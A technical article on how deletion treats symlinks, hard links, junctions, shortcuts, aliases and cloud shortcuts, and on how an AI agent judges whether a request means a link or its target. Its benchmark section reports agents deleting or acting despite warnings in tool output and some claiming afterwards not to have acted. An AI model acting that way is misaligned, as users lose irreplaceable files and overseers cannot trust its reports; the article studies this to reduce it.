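# Deleting symbolic links, shortcuts and aliases without deleting their targets

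## What links, shortcuts and aliases are, and what deletion removes

A link, shortcut or alias is a small object, on a computer or in an online drive, that points to a file or folder stored elsewhere, called its target. People use these pointers to make one folder appear in several places without copying its contents. Deleting a pointer usually leaves the target alone, but with some commands, tools and ways of writing the path, the deletion follows the pointer and destroys the real files.

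AI agents (language models that run commands on someone's computer) routinely delete files, and they encounter the same pointers that people do. The program that runs an agent's tool calls and applies permission rules to them is called a harness. Developers often give an agent its own worktree, an extra working folder of a repository in the version-control system Git, so that it can work apart from the main copy.

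### Names and stored data

A folder works as a list of names. On Linux and macOS, each name leads to an inode number, which identifies the file's record on that disk. The contents belong to the record, not the name, so deleting a file starts with removing a name from a folder. The Linux manual page *unlink(2)* describes the system call for this as "delete a name and possibly the file it refers to". Unlinking, in this sense, removes the name without following it.

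An example shows when the "possibly" applies. A folder named `Reports` holds three files: `budget.txt`, `notes.txt` and `plan.txt`. A second folder, `Desk`, holds six objects that lead to `Reports` or its contents. `figures.txt` is a hard link to `budget.txt`. The other five point to the `Reports` folder itself: a symbolic link, a junction, a Windows shortcut file, a macOS alias and a cloud shortcut. No single system offers all six, so the reader has to picture the same two folders on a Windows PC, on a Mac and in Google Drive.

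A hard link is a second name for the same stored file. The file system counts each file's names. If a file's only name is `budget.txt`, the count is 1, and creating `figures.txt` as a hard link to it raises the count to 2. Deleting `budget.txt` lowers the count to 1, and the data stay complete under `figures.txt`. The system frees the space only after `figures.txt` is deleted too, which brings the count to 0. Even then, under the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, the contents remain until every process that has the file open has closed it (IEEE and The Open Group, *unlink(3p)*, 2017).

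The manual page *symlink(7)* describes a hard link as indistinguishable from the file's first name, since both refer to the same inode. On NTFS, the usual Windows file system, users can delete hard links in any order, according to Microsoft's *Hard links and junctions*. If `figures.txt` and `budget.txt` are hard links to the same file, clearing the read-only attribute on `figures.txt` in order to delete it also clears the attribute for `budget.txt`, although a listing of `budget.txt` may still show the old setting.

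Hard links work only for files, and only within one volume (a disk, or a part of one with its own file system). A second way into the whole `Reports` folder requires one of the other five objects, none of which adds to the count. Deleting `Reports` and its three files therefore removes the data of `notes.txt` and `plan.txt`, however many shortcuts lead there. Only the data of `budget.txt` remains, under the name `figures.txt`.

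### Pointers that store a path or an identity

A symbolic link, or symlink, is a file-system entry that contains only the text of a path. In a sample listing in Baeldung's *How to Remove Symbolic Links* (2024), a link to `/etc/hostname` has a size of 13 bytes, one for each character in the path. Because a symlink points to a name and not to a stored object, it can lead to a folder, to another disk, or to a target that no longer exists, in which case it is called a dangling link. Windows also allows dangling links, and according to Microsoft's *Programming Considerations (Local File Systems)*, it does not check for a target when someone creates a link.

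A dangling link can start working again. If a user deletes `Reports` and later makes a new folder with the same name in the same place, the old symlink leads to the new folder. A link's past target is therefore weak evidence of its current one.

A junction is a Windows folder entry that redirects to another folder by its absolute path (the full path from the drive letter down). In Russinovich's (2016) example in *Junction v1.07*, the folder `D:\WIN` redirects to `C:\WINNT\SYSTEM32`, so a program that opens `D:\WIN\DRIVERS` reaches `C:\WINNT\SYSTEM32\DRIVERS`. Junctions can lead only to folders on the same computer's local volumes. A junction does not preserve its target, and if the target is deleted, the junction remains but points to nothing. Microsoft's statement that, apart from the folder and volume limits, junctions "operate identically to hard links" is therefore a poor guide to deletion.

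Windows builds both symlinks and junctions on reparse points. A reparse point is a marker on a file or folder, consisting of a type tag and a block of data. Microsoft's *Reparse points* explains that when the file system opens a marked entry, it looks for the filter (an add-on to the file system) that matches the tag, and the filter then processes the entry according to the data. A reparse point does not always mark a link. Microsoft's old Remote Storage Server, for example, used reparse points on stub files whose contents it had moved to tape.

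Shortcut files and aliases look like links on screen but are ordinary files to the operating system. A Windows shortcut file (`.lnk`) records its target's location and details such as an icon, a working folder and command-line arguments. The Windows shell, the program behind the desktop and file manager, opens the target when a user double-clicks the shortcut. Microsoft's *Shell Links* states that deleting the link file does not affect its target.

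An alias is the macOS counterpart, an ordinary file that records both a path and an identity number. Finder, the macOS file manager, can resolve it, and so can any program that calls the right system function. The identity number makes an alias less likely to break than a symlink. The Eclectic Light Company's *Links, aliases and the decline of paths* (2024) describes a demonstration with a symlink, a hard link and an alias to one document. Renaming the enclosing folder broke the symlink, and copying the links to another volume turned the hard link into a separate file. Only the alias still worked after every change. macOS includes no command-line tool for resolving aliases, so shell commands normally treat an alias as an ordinary file.

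A cloud shortcut is an entry in an online drive that refers to an item in another folder or account. In Google Drive, it is a separate file that holds the target's identifier, `targetId`, according to Google's developer guide *Создать ярлык для файла на Диске* ("Create a shortcut to a Drive file"). Google's help pages for Drive users list three causes of a broken shortcut: the original is in the trash, someone has permanently deleted it, or the user does not have permission to open it. A broken shortcut therefore does not prove that the target is gone.

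Following, or resolving, a link means going from it to its target before acting. The six objects differ most in which software follows them.

| Object in `Desk` | Where the pointer sits | What follows it | After deletion of the object | After deletion of its target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard link (`figures.txt`) | In the folder's list of names, as a second name for one stored file | The operating system, at every use | `budget.txt` keeps its data; the count falls from 2 to 1 | Deleting the name `budget.txt` leaves the data under `figures.txt` |
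| Symlink | In an entry of its own that holds a path | The operating system; for the last name in a path, it depends on the call | `Reports` and its three files remain | The link remains and dangles |
| Junction | In reparse data on a folder entry | Windows; for the last name in a path, it depends on the call | `Reports` and its three files remain | The junction remains and dangles |
| Shortcut file | Inside an ordinary `.lnk` file | The Windows shell, or a program that resolves it | `Reports` and its three files remain | The file remains; the shell searches for a match at the next use |
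| Alias | Inside an ordinary macOS file | Finder, or a program that resolves it | `Reports` and its three files remain | The file remains; it may lead to a new item at the old path |
| Cloud shortcut | In a drive entry that holds the target's identifier | The cloud service, or a program that reads the identifier | `Reports` and its three files remain | The shortcut remains and breaks |

The fourth column assumes that the deletion acts on the object itself, and documentation for each system supports that as the normal case. Microsoft notes in its reference for the function `RemoveDirectory2` that removing a junction leaves the target folder unaffected, whether or not that folder is empty. In a teaching example from Hofstra University, a user enters a linked folder, adds a file there and later removes the link. The file is still in the real folder, where it had been all along.

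### How the system reads a path

Whether a deletion acts on a link or on its target depends largely on how the operating system turns a path into a file. The Linux manual page *path_resolution(7)* describes the procedure. Suppose the symlink in `Desk` is named `reports-link`, and the path is `/Desk/reports-link/budget.txt`. The system starts at the top of the file tree, finds the folder `Desk`, and looks inside it for `reports-link`. Because `reports-link` is a symlink, the system reads the path stored in it, goes to `Reports`, and looks for `budget.txt` there. The search has then left `Desk`, though this isn't visible in the original path. The system also follows links that lead to other links, but it returns an error if the whole path involves more than 40.

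Nearly every system call follows a symbolic link in the middle of a path. When the link is the last name, as in `/Desk/reports-link`, the result depends on the call. `stat` returns the target's details, `lstat` returns the link's own details, and `unlink` removes the link. Adding a slash at the end, as in `/Desk/reports-link/`, forces the system to resolve the link as if more names came after it. Commands differ in what they do next, and Baeldung shows the Linux command `rm` failing with an error on such a path.

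### Three routes to a lost target

A deletion can reach the target in three ways: the system follows the path before it deletes, a recursive deletion descends through a link, or a program resolves the pointer itself.

A command can delete a file through a link even when every tool works correctly. Deleting `/Desk/reports-link/budget.txt` removes the name `budget.txt` from `Reports`, as the rules of path resolution require, even if the person or agent who typed the command believed that everything under `Desk` was a disposable copy. On Windows, the usual function for deleting a file, `DeleteFile`, removes a symlink and leaves its target alone. A program can also delete a file by opening it with `CreateFile` and a flag that makes Windows delete the file on closing. Microsoft's *Symbolic Link Effects on File Systems Functions* specifies that this method affects the target unless the program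 also sets a flag to open the reparse point itself. The user doesn't see whether the program has set that second flag.

Recursive deletion means deleting a folder by first deleting everything inside it. Tools work this way because the basic call for removing a folder fails unless the folder is empty. A tool that deletes `Desk` lists its contents and tests each item, deleting files immediately and repeating the process for folders. If the tool uses `lstat`, it identifies `reports-link` as a link and deletes only the link. If it uses `stat`, it identifies `reports-link` as a folder and deletes the three files in `Reports`. The hard link would not preserve the contents of `budget.txt` here, because `figures.txt` is in `Desk` and is also deleted, which takes the link count from 2 to 0.

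According to *symlink(7)*, Linux tools that walk through folders conventionally do not follow links to folders unless the user sets an option, and `rm` has no such option and never follows them. The page also describes older systems as handling links in a "somewhat ad-hoc fashion", and programs with their own deletion code need not observe the convention. For example, in *CMake "remove_directory" command is inconsistent on Windows*, a bug report on a widely used tool for building software, a user describes running the tool's folder-removal command on a junction and losing the contents of the real folder. This is one user's account of one tool, but it includes the commands needed to repeat it.

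The remaining way to delete a target works with every pointer in the example except the hard link. A program reads the pointer, works out where the target is and then deletes that location. The operating system receives an ordinary path to a folder, so its rules for sparing targets no longer apply. A program can do this without its author intending it. On macOS, one function resolves both aliases and symlinks, as a developer noted on an Apple mailing list in *Re: Directory enumeration gives wrong file type for aliases*. A reply there pointed out that Finder calls both "aliases".

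A shortcut or alias can also resolve to the wrong target. According to Microsoft, when a Windows shortcut's target is missing from its recorded location, the system first tries a link-tracking service, then looks in the same folder for an object with the same creation time and attributes. Finally, it searches other folders and local drives for anything with the same name or creation time. A shortcut to a deleted `Reports` could in principle resolve to an unrelated folder called `Reports`. Aliases carry a similar risk because, since Mac OS X 10.2, they have tried the path before the identity. An alias therefore leads to whatever now occupies the old path, according to Apple's *Aliases and Symbolic Links*, which Apple last updated in 2011 and has since retired.

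The equivalent mistake with a cloud shortcut is to read its `targetId` and ask the service to delete that item. Google lets only a file's owner delete it, which protects other people's files but not a target owned by the account the user's agent is signed in to.

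## Deciding whether the request means the link or its target

Suppose a user asks an agent to "delete the reports folder in `Desk`", and the only match is `/Desk/reports-link`, the symlink to `Reports`. The user could mean the link, which takes up only a few bytes, or the real folder with its three files. The file system permits both deletions, so the command can run without an error even if the agent picked the wrong one.

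An agent can choose the link or its target by default, without showing in its output that there was a choice. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) lists this as one of three types of misaligned action, in which the agent "arbitrarily resolves an underspecified query" and acts without clarification. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent only to "handle" a payment request, which could mean paying it, rejecting it or asking the user for confirmation. "Delete the linked folder" sounds more exact but is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean deleting the link or the folder it points to.

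### Reading the request

| Request | Likelier meaning | What could change or settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Get rid of the shortcut" | The link | The user calls any folder on the desktop a shortcut |
| "Delete the linked folder" | Either one | Earlier messages about the files inside, or about the link |
| "Remove the data in `reports-link`" | The target's contents | The user believes that `Desk` holds a separate copy |
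| "Free up space" | The target | The target is on a different disk from the full one |

Verbs are little help in telling whether a request means the link or its target, because people use "delete", "remove" and "get rid of" for both links and folders. Nouns are more useful, since "shortcut" and "link" suggest the link itself, while "data", "files" and "photos" suggest the target's contents. "Linked folder" is ambiguous because it could mean either the folder that a link points to or the link itself.

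The purpose of the request is often better evidence than its wording. A user who wants to free space is more likely to mean the target, because removing a link frees almost none. But the agent should check which disk is full, since people often create a link after moving a bulky folder to a larger disk. If `Reports` is on the larger disk, deleting it frees nothing on the original one. A surviving hard link such as `figures.txt` would also reduce the space gained.

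In other cases, the user's purpose suggests that they mean the link. A user who has finished with a worktree wants the extra working folder deleted. If that folder contains a link to packages installed in the main copy, the request doesn't cover those packages. A user who complains that a program keeps loading old settings through a certain path probably wants the path changed and may still need the settings.

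On a shared machine, the user's account may have permission to delete a folder that belongs to a colleague or a team, even if the user has no authority to delete it. If the target belongs to someone else, the user is less likely to be asking to delete it, and a wrong guess by the agent does more damage. The same is true when other programs or links use the target. An agent can search for them, but the target holds no list of the links that lead to it. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that nobody else depends on the folder, especially if other computers reach it over a network.

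The agent also has to judge whether the user knows that the path is a link. A user who wrote "symlink", or who created the link an hour ago, probably worded the request with both the link and its target in mind. But a user who mentions "that huge folder on my desktop" may have seen only a folder icon. In that case, the agent can't tell from the wording which one they want deleted, and can only estimate what they would say if they knew about the link.

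OpenAI addresses this kind of estimate in its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. In a passage from the October 2026 edition that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI tells the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, but not to treat its prediction as "a decision the user has already made". For an irreversible deletion, that is a strong reason to tell the user about the link first.

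### The choice as an expected cost

Let p be the probability that the user means the target. Let A be the cost of leaving the target in place when the user meant it, and L the loss from deleting it when they didn't, both in minutes of the user's time. If the agent removes only the link, the expected cost is pA. If it deletes the target, the expected cost is (1 − p)L. Removing only the link is better when

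(1 − p)L > pA

which is the same as saying that p is below L / (L + A). A question has a cost of its own. If the answer settles the matter, asking is the best choice when the question costs less than both pA and (1 − p)L.

The two examples below differ only in A. In both, p is 0.9, L is 2,000 minutes (about 33 hours of work to recreate the files), and asking a question takes 1 minute.

| Action | Expected cost if A = 1 | Expected cost if A = 30 |
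|---|---|---|
| Remove only the link and report where the target is | 0.9 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Ask first | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Delete the target | 200 minutes | 200 minutes |

When A is 1, nothing urgent depends on the target, so the agent should remove the link and report the target's path. If the user wanted the target deleted too, they can say so after reading the report. Acting is only a tenth of a minute faster than asking. The main reason to act is that the report gives the user the same information as the question would, without holding up the work.

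A is 30 when the disk is full and the user loses half an hour before finding out that the deletion freed no space. The agent should then ask, almost regardless of p, because with these values of A and L, asking has the lowest expected loss for any p between about 3.3% and 99.95%.

In both examples the user probably means the target, but deleting it without asking is still by far the worst choice. With A at 1, p would have to exceed 99.95% before deletion became the best option. An inference from "free up space" can't justify that much confidence, though an explicit instruction such as "delete `/Reports` itself, the real folder" might.

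The agent has to guess the model's two most important inputs, p and L, and the result is only as reliable as those guesses. The agent estimates p from the same reading of the request that may be wrong. L is often unknown until someone looks for a missing file, and the loss of the only copy of a family's photos can't be measured in minutes. Part of the loss may also fall on people outside the conversation.

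Several simplifications could change the answer:

- A question doesn't always settle the matter. If one answer in a hundred is wrong, the cost of asking in the full-disk example rises from 1 minute to about 3.3, still far below 27.
- The price of a question depends on whether the user is there. If the work has to stop overnight for an answer, asking costs 480 minutes, and removing only the link becomes the cheapest choice even with a full disk.
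- The agent can lower L. If it moves the target to the trash and recovery would take 5 minutes, the expected loss from a wrong guess falls to half a minute. This doesn't help with a full disk, though, because a folder in the trash on the same disk still takes up space.
- The model assumes that removing the link does no harm. A program that uses the link may stop working until someone recreates it, which is quick only if the agent has kept the stored path.

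### Wording the question and the reply

Asking "Are you sure you want to delete this folder?" is nearly useless here, because a user who doesn't know about the link will say yes. The question has to mention both the link and its target: "`/Desk/reports-link` is a link to `/Reports`, which holds three files. Should I remove only the link, or delete the real folder too?"

Once the meaning is clear, there are four cases. In each, the reply should give the full paths of what the agent removed and what it left.

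| What the user wants | What the agent does | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Only the link gone | Reads and keeps the stored path, then removes the link | "I removed the link `/Desk/reports-link`. The folder it led to, `/Reports`, is still there with its three files." |
| Only the target gone | Deletes `/Reports` by its own path and leaves the link | "I deleted `/Reports` and its three files. The link `/Desk/reports-link` is still there but leads nowhere." |
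| Both gone | Records the target's path, deletes the target by that path, then removes the link | "I deleted `/Reports` and its three files, and removed `/Desk/reports-link`, which led there." |
| The link to lead elsewhere | Records the old path, replaces the link and leaves the old target | "`/Desk/reports-link` now leads to `/Archive`. It used to lead to `/Reports`, which I haven't changed." |

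Recording the target's path before deleting anything matters most when both the link and its target are to be deleted. The link may be the only record of the target's location, so an agent that deletes the link first may have to search for the target folder, and it may find a different one with the same name.

A request that refers to the target may cover only its contents. If the cache is a link to a folder on another disk, a user who says "empty the cache" probably wants to delete the folder's contents and keep the folder. If the agent deletes the folder too, the link dangles and the program that writes through it may fail.

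When the user wants the link to point elsewhere, the agent should replace the link itself. If it copies new files to the link's path instead, they end up in the old target.

### What AI developers' guidance recommends

The closest published counterpart to the cost rule is in the October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which tells models to follow the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. When an agent is unsure of the user's goals, it should choose the careful course and keep the "expected irreversible costs" of a misunderstanding as low as it can. In the terms used above, that means giving most weight to (1 − p)L. The *Model Spec* lists deleting files on a user's computer as a side effect to control. It says the model should prefer steps it can easily reverse, and it suggests backups and dry runs before steps the model can't reverse.

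One of its examples resembles the problem of links. A user asks for help cleaning up their email by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting old promotional messages. In the approved reply, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotional messages instead of deleting them. In the disapproved reply, it starts deleting immediately. Removing a link but leaving its target is much like archiving, because the user gets a tidier folder and can still change their mind.

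OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need to exercise judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while remaining faithful to human intent. Mowshowitz compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. However, OpenAI moved its principle on controlling side effects from the "root" level, which users can't override, to the "user" level, which they can. A user who explicitly tells the agent to delete without asking now has a clearer basis for waiving that caution, but the instruction still doesn't establish whether the user meant the link or its target.

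According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), under the new edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should state their assumption or ask when something is unclear or sensitive, or when an action is costly. In the example given, an agent pays invoices automatically but checks with the user when the bank details have changed. Finding that a "folder" is really a link is a similar surprise, because the routine task no longer matches what the user probably had in mind.

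In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally" and to seek clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also warns Claude against actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm in the world, even on request. This presumably doesn't rule out all permanent deletion, though a literal reading might, because Anthropic also wants Claude to respect users' right to decide matters within their own purview.

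Both companies also discourage needless questions. Anthropic counts it as a fault when Claude checks in "more than necessary for simple agentic tasks". In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says agents are expected to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. So the guidance supports asking about real doubts and irreversible steps, but leaves the model to recognize them.

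Product settings can shift some of that judgment from the model to the user. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* says that Claude Code, the company's command-line coding tool, needs human approval by default before it modifies code or systems, though users can give lasting permission for routine tasks. An approval prompt is a weaker safeguard than a question about the link, because the link's path in the prompt can look like the path of an ordinary folder.

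Published guidance is also weak evidence of what models do. KIberblick points out that OpenAI says its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' specifications, reports that significant gaps remain.

### Experiments on whether agents ask

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment, which tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask for clarification in the other. A model passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

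The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%. The highest pass rate was 53.3% for pairs about ambiguous actions and for pairs about high-stakes actions. On average, models handled 80.6% of the "act" versions correctly, but only 59.1% of the versions in which they should have held back.

The most worrying result for deletion is that the models correctly held back less often on tasks that change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file (58.5%), than on tasks that only called for information (61.8%). The difference is small, but they should have held back more often on tasks that change something. Their behavior showed little sign of responding to L in the cost rule.

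Seeing a warning often didn't stop the agents either. In some tasks, the reason to stop appeared only during the work. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent had already received that reason in a tool's output and carried on. A folder listing that marks `reports-link` as a link is the same kind of warning, so an agent can run the right check and still delete the target. In 2.6% of the runs where agents should have held back, they acted and then claimed they hadn't. For GPT-5.1, the rate was 10.1% on tasks that change something.

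These results are indirect evidence about links, because the tasks involve things like flight bookings, bank transfers and policy documents. Language models generated the tasks, and each model tested attempted each task once. Liu and colleagues submitted the paper in May 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since then. It is still the best available evidence on whether agents stop when a request is unclear, because its evaluation penalizes both rashness and excessive caution.

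Two other benchmarks measure how well agents ask questions in programming work. *ClarEval* (2026) takes clear coding problems and makes them ambiguous, for instance by replacing technical terms with phrases such as "special number". *SWE-Clar* (2026) has an agent question a simulated client about missing requirements before it builds the software. Both instruct the agent to ask about unclear points, so they provide little evidence of whether an agent would stop on its own before deleting a folder.

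*SWE-Clar* also gives its coding agents unusually good answers, because a supervisor agent checks each of the client's replies for accuracy and completeness before the coding agent sees it. Nobody checks a real user's replies this way, and a user who doesn't know about the link can confidently give the wrong answer.

If nobody is available to clarify whether the request means the link or its target, the agent can quit the task. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) examines quitting when instructions are ambiguous or the potential for irreversible harm is high. It covers 12 models in 144 high-stakes scenarios and describes quitting as an effective way to prevent harmful actions. With a link, the agent rarely has to abandon the whole task, because it can leave the target alone and finish everything else.

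### How often to ask

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) makes the general case for stopping. A user can discard a chatbot's wrong answer, but the effects of an agent's mistake persist, and an early irreversible step limits what anyone can correct later. The user may also never see the agent decide to go ahead. The paper's remedy, as Liu and colleagues describe it, is a checkpoint that blocks any tool call that lacks specification, verification or authority. A deletion through a link could fail this check because the request doesn't identify the object, nobody has looked up where the link leads, or the target belongs to someone else.

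Frequent questions would take up the user's time and make the answers less reliable. In a cleanup of 200 links, asking about each one would take more than three hours at a minute per question. OpenAI warned in 2025 that repeated confirmations of trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". The user would then say yes automatically even when a question concerned a real folder of files.

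Caution can also make an agent worse at clear tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model in *AgentAbstain* that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at completing the tasks it should have carried out (76.5%). Across all models and categories, better restraint tended to go with worse performance on tasks that called for action, though the correlation was weak (−0.25).

Avoiding needless questions conflicts less with avoiding mistaken deletions for links than for most deletions, because an agent can usually take an easy, reversible step first. It can remove the link, keep the stored path and report where the target is without asking. It should ask if leaving the target in place would hold the user up, or if it is about to delete the target based on an inference. For 200 links, it can ask one question that lists the separate targets, which gives the user a reason to read it.

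## Checking what a path is before deleting it

An agent can report a link, or ask about it, only if it has noticed that the path is one. Before it deletes anything, it needs to answer four questions in this order:

1. Is the last name in the path a link?
2. If so, where does the link lead?
3. Is a folder earlier in the path a link, so that the deletion would happen somewhere else?
4. Does anything rely on the link?

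The commands for the first two differ between Windows and Unix-like systems. Shortcut files and macOS aliases look like ordinary files in all the tests below, and detecting a cloud shortcut requires querying the cloud service.

### Testing the last name on Linux and macOS

According to *stat(2)*, the system calls `lstat` (which describes a link itself) and `stat` (which follows it) return the same kind of record, including a file's type, size, inode number and count of names. Confusingly, the shell command that is also called `stat` behaves like `lstat` unless the user adds `-L`. On Linux:

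```
$ stat -c '%F, %s bytes, inode %i' /Desk/reports-link
symbolic link, 8 bytes, inode 4101
$ stat -L -c '%F, %s bytes, inode %i' /Desk/reports-link
directory, 4096 bytes, inode 2050
```

The macOS equivalent of the first command is `stat -f '%HT' /Desk/reports-link`. If the command without `-L` prints "symbolic link", the agent can read the link and, after the other checks, unlink it. If it prints "directory", the last name in the path is a real folder, and a recursive deletion will destroy its contents.

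Scripts that start by testing whether a path exists can miss dangling links. `stat` returns the same error for a dangling link as for a path that doesn't exist, and `test -e` in the shell and `os.path.exists` in Python are both false. An agent that relies on these checks could tell the user that a link is gone while it is still in the folder. `lstat` and Python's `os.path.lexists` find the link even when its target is missing.

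The shortest test for a symlink is `test -L`, and a single extra character can defeat it:

```
$ test -L /Desk/reports-link && echo link || echo "not a link"
link
$ test -L /Desk/reports-link/ && echo link || echo "not a link"
not a link
```

Both results are correct, because the slash makes the second command examine `/Reports`, an ordinary folder. It is easy to produce such paths by accident. For example, the wildcard `/Desk/*/` gives a path ending in a slash for every folder in `Desk` and every link to a folder. An agent should remove the slash before testing the path, then pass exactly the same text to the deletion command so that it deletes what it checked.

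On Windows, the effect of the slash depends on the software. Go's standard `os` package applies the Unix rule there too. Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, uses the libuv library to handle files. As of June 2024, libuv's `stat` and `lstat` both strip the slash on Windows before they look at the path.

### Reading where the link leads

`readlink` prints the path that a symlink stores. If the last name isn't a symlink, it prints nothing and returns an error status.

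```
$ readlink /Desk/reports-link
/Reports
```

This is the text to save before removing the link. It shows only the link's immediate target, and `/Reports` could itself be a link. The text may also be a relative path such as `../Reports`, which the system reads from the folder that holds the link. An agent that looks up `../Reports` from another folder may find a different folder, or none.

`realpath` follows every link in the path and prints the final location. On Linux it accepts a path whose last component doesn't exist, so it can print a plausible location for a dangling link. With `-e`, it fails if any component is missing. Python's `realpath` also accepts missing components unless the caller sets `strict=True`.

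`realpath` is useful for comparing locations and for showing the user where a link leads, but deleting the path it returns is dangerous. If a program resolves every path with `realpath` before deleting it, `/Desk/reports-link` becomes `/Reports`, and the program deletes the real folder instead of the link.

When the path is a real folder, the agent also needs to know about links inside it. `find` lists them:

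```
$ find /Desk -type l -printf '%p -> %l\n'
/Desk/reports-link -> /Reports
```

On macOS, `-ls` replaces the `-printf` part. By default, `find` doesn't follow the links it encounters. With `-L` it does, and `-type l` then matches only links it can't follow, such as dangling ones. `find -L /Desk -type l` would therefore print nothing here, which an agent could easily misread as "no links". `find` also can't list folders that the account has no permission to read, and a script that discards error messages will hide the failure.

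### Identifying links on Windows

Symlinks and junctions are both reparse points, so the reparse-point attribute is the first thing to look for. PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, can show it together with the type of link and the target:

```
PS> Get-Item C:\Desk\reports-junction -Force |
      Format-List Attributes, LinkType, Target
Attributes : Directory, ReparsePoint
LinkType   : Junction
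Target     : C:\Reports
```

If `ReparsePoint` is missing, the item is neither a symlink nor a junction. If it is present, the agent still has to check what type of reparse point the item is. On Windows Server, for example, a service that removes duplicate data to save space turns regular files into reparse points. The Go developers had to allow for these files because they still behave more or less like regular files.

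An empty `LinkType` does not prove that a path is an ordinary file. According to Microsoft's *about FileSystem Provider*, Windows supplies no `LinkType` or `LinkTarget` for AppExecLinks, which it creates when someone installs an app from the Microsoft Store. Scripts that compare the exact text of `LinkType` or `Mode` also need care, because published examples differ. Microsoft's page gives the `LinkType` value for symlinks as `SymLink`, but sample output posted on GitHub in 2014 has `SymbolicLink`. The letter `l`, which marks a link in the `Mode` column, comes last in that sample but first in Microsoft's current example.

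In the older command prompt, `dir /AL` lists only reparse points. *Quickly view all symbolic links, junction points and hard links* explains that `/A` selects by attribute, `L` stands for reparse points, and adding `/S` extends the search to subfolders.

```
C:\>dir /AL C:\Desk
12/01/2026  10:00 AM    <JUNCTION>     reports-junction [C:\Reports]
12/01/2026  10:00 AM    <SYMLINKD>     reports-link [C:\Reports]
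```

An ordinary folder is labelled `<DIR>`. `<SYMLINKD>` marks a symlink created for a folder and `<SYMLINK>` one created for a file, but the label may not match the target. The OpenJDK bug report *(fs) Files.newDirectoryStream("symlink") throws NotDirectoryException (win)* includes a listing from October 2025 in which an entry marked `<SYMLINK>` leads to a folder. Java could list that folder through the other links but not through this one.

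`fsutil` is the tool to use when the others leave the type unclear. Scivision's *Windows symbolic links and reparse points* recommends it for finding a reparse point's type. The command is `fsutil reparsepoint query`, followed by the path, and its output begins with the tag:

```
Reparse Tag Value : 0xa0000003
Tag value: Microsoft
Tag value: Name Surrogate
Tag value: Mount Point
```

The number for a symlink is `0xa000000c`. The junction number above also covers mounted volumes, which are whole disks or partitions that Windows shows as folders. A contributor to a Python (2017) bug discussion suggests telling them apart with the Windows function `GetVolumePathName`, which returns the folder's own path if it is a mounted volume. Their stored targets also differ, since a junction's is a path with a drive letter and a mounted volume's is a long volume identifier.

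Russinovich's Junction tool can also check for junctions. `junction C:\Desk\reports-junction` tests one path, and `junction -s C:\Desk` lists the junctions below a folder. But Russinovich documents an exit code of 0 both for success and for a failed check, such as when the file doesn't exist, so an agent has to read the tool's text output.

All of these commands can mislead an agent about a junction on a network drive. In a bug report to the Go project, `dir` lists a junction on drive `X:` that leads to `c:\alex\localdir`. That path refers to the server's `C:` drive, and the folder doesn't exist on the computer where the user ran the command. In a Python (2022) mailing-list discussion, Eryk Sun warns against reading such a target as a local path, because a program could then change or delete the wrong computer's files. If the local computer has a folder with the same path, an agent asked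 to delete "the target" would delete that folder instead.

### Why a test for symlinks can miss junctions

Programs usually test for links through their language's library, and the libraries disagree about junctions.

| Test | Result for a folder symlink | Result for a junction |
|---|---|---|
| Python, `os.path.islink` | True | False |
| Python 3.12 and later, `os.path.isjunction` | False | True |
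| Node.js, `lstat` and then `isSymbolicLink` | True | True, if the target path has a drive letter |
| .NET, `LinkTarget` | The target's path | The target's path |
| Go 1.22, `Lstat` | Symlink | Symlink |
| Go 1.23, `Lstat` | Symlink | Irregular file |

Python's result for junctions is the most likely to cause a deletion. Cleanup code often unlinks a path if `islink` returns True, and otherwise deletes it recursively if `isdir` returns True. For a junction, `islink` returns False, but `isdir` follows links and returns True, so the code attempts a recursive deletion. What happens then depends on the deletion function. In one Python bug report, `islink` returned False for `C:\Documents and Settings`, a junction that Windows creates, although `stat` and `lstat` returned different file numbers, which meant that `stat` had followed the junction.

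Charles Machalow proposed a separate test for junctions in a message on The Mail Archive (2022), and Python 3.12 added one, `isjunction`. It compares the reparse tag from `lstat` with the tag for mount points, according to a copy of the Python code on remotebranch.eu. It should therefore also return True for a mounted volume, which has the same tag. Programs on Python 3.8 to 3.11 can make the same comparison using `st_reparse_tag`.

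Deno's *lstat*, a copy of Node's documentation, mentions only symlinks, but the June 2024 source code shows how `lstat` handles junctions. It reports a junction as a symlink if the target begins with a drive letter, but doesn't do so for mounted volumes. The function that reads the entries of an open folder checks the "directory" attribute first, and Windows sets that attribute on junctions, so the listing gives the type "directory" for an item that `lstat` reports as a symlink. The database system PostgreSQL had the same fault until its developers reversed the order of the checks, as they explain in *Fix get_dirent_type() for Windows junction points*. It is safer to run `lstat` on each item than to trust the type in a folder listing.

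In .NET, the `LinkTarget` property returns the target's path for symlinks and junctions and null for anything that isn't a link, according to Microsoft's *FileSystemInfo.LinkTarget Property*. A program can follow a chain of links to its end by calling `ResolveLinkTarget` with its second argument set to true. Microsoft's *Directory.ResolveLinkTarget(String, Boolean) Method* states that the call returns a result whether or not the target exists, so the program has to test for the target separately.

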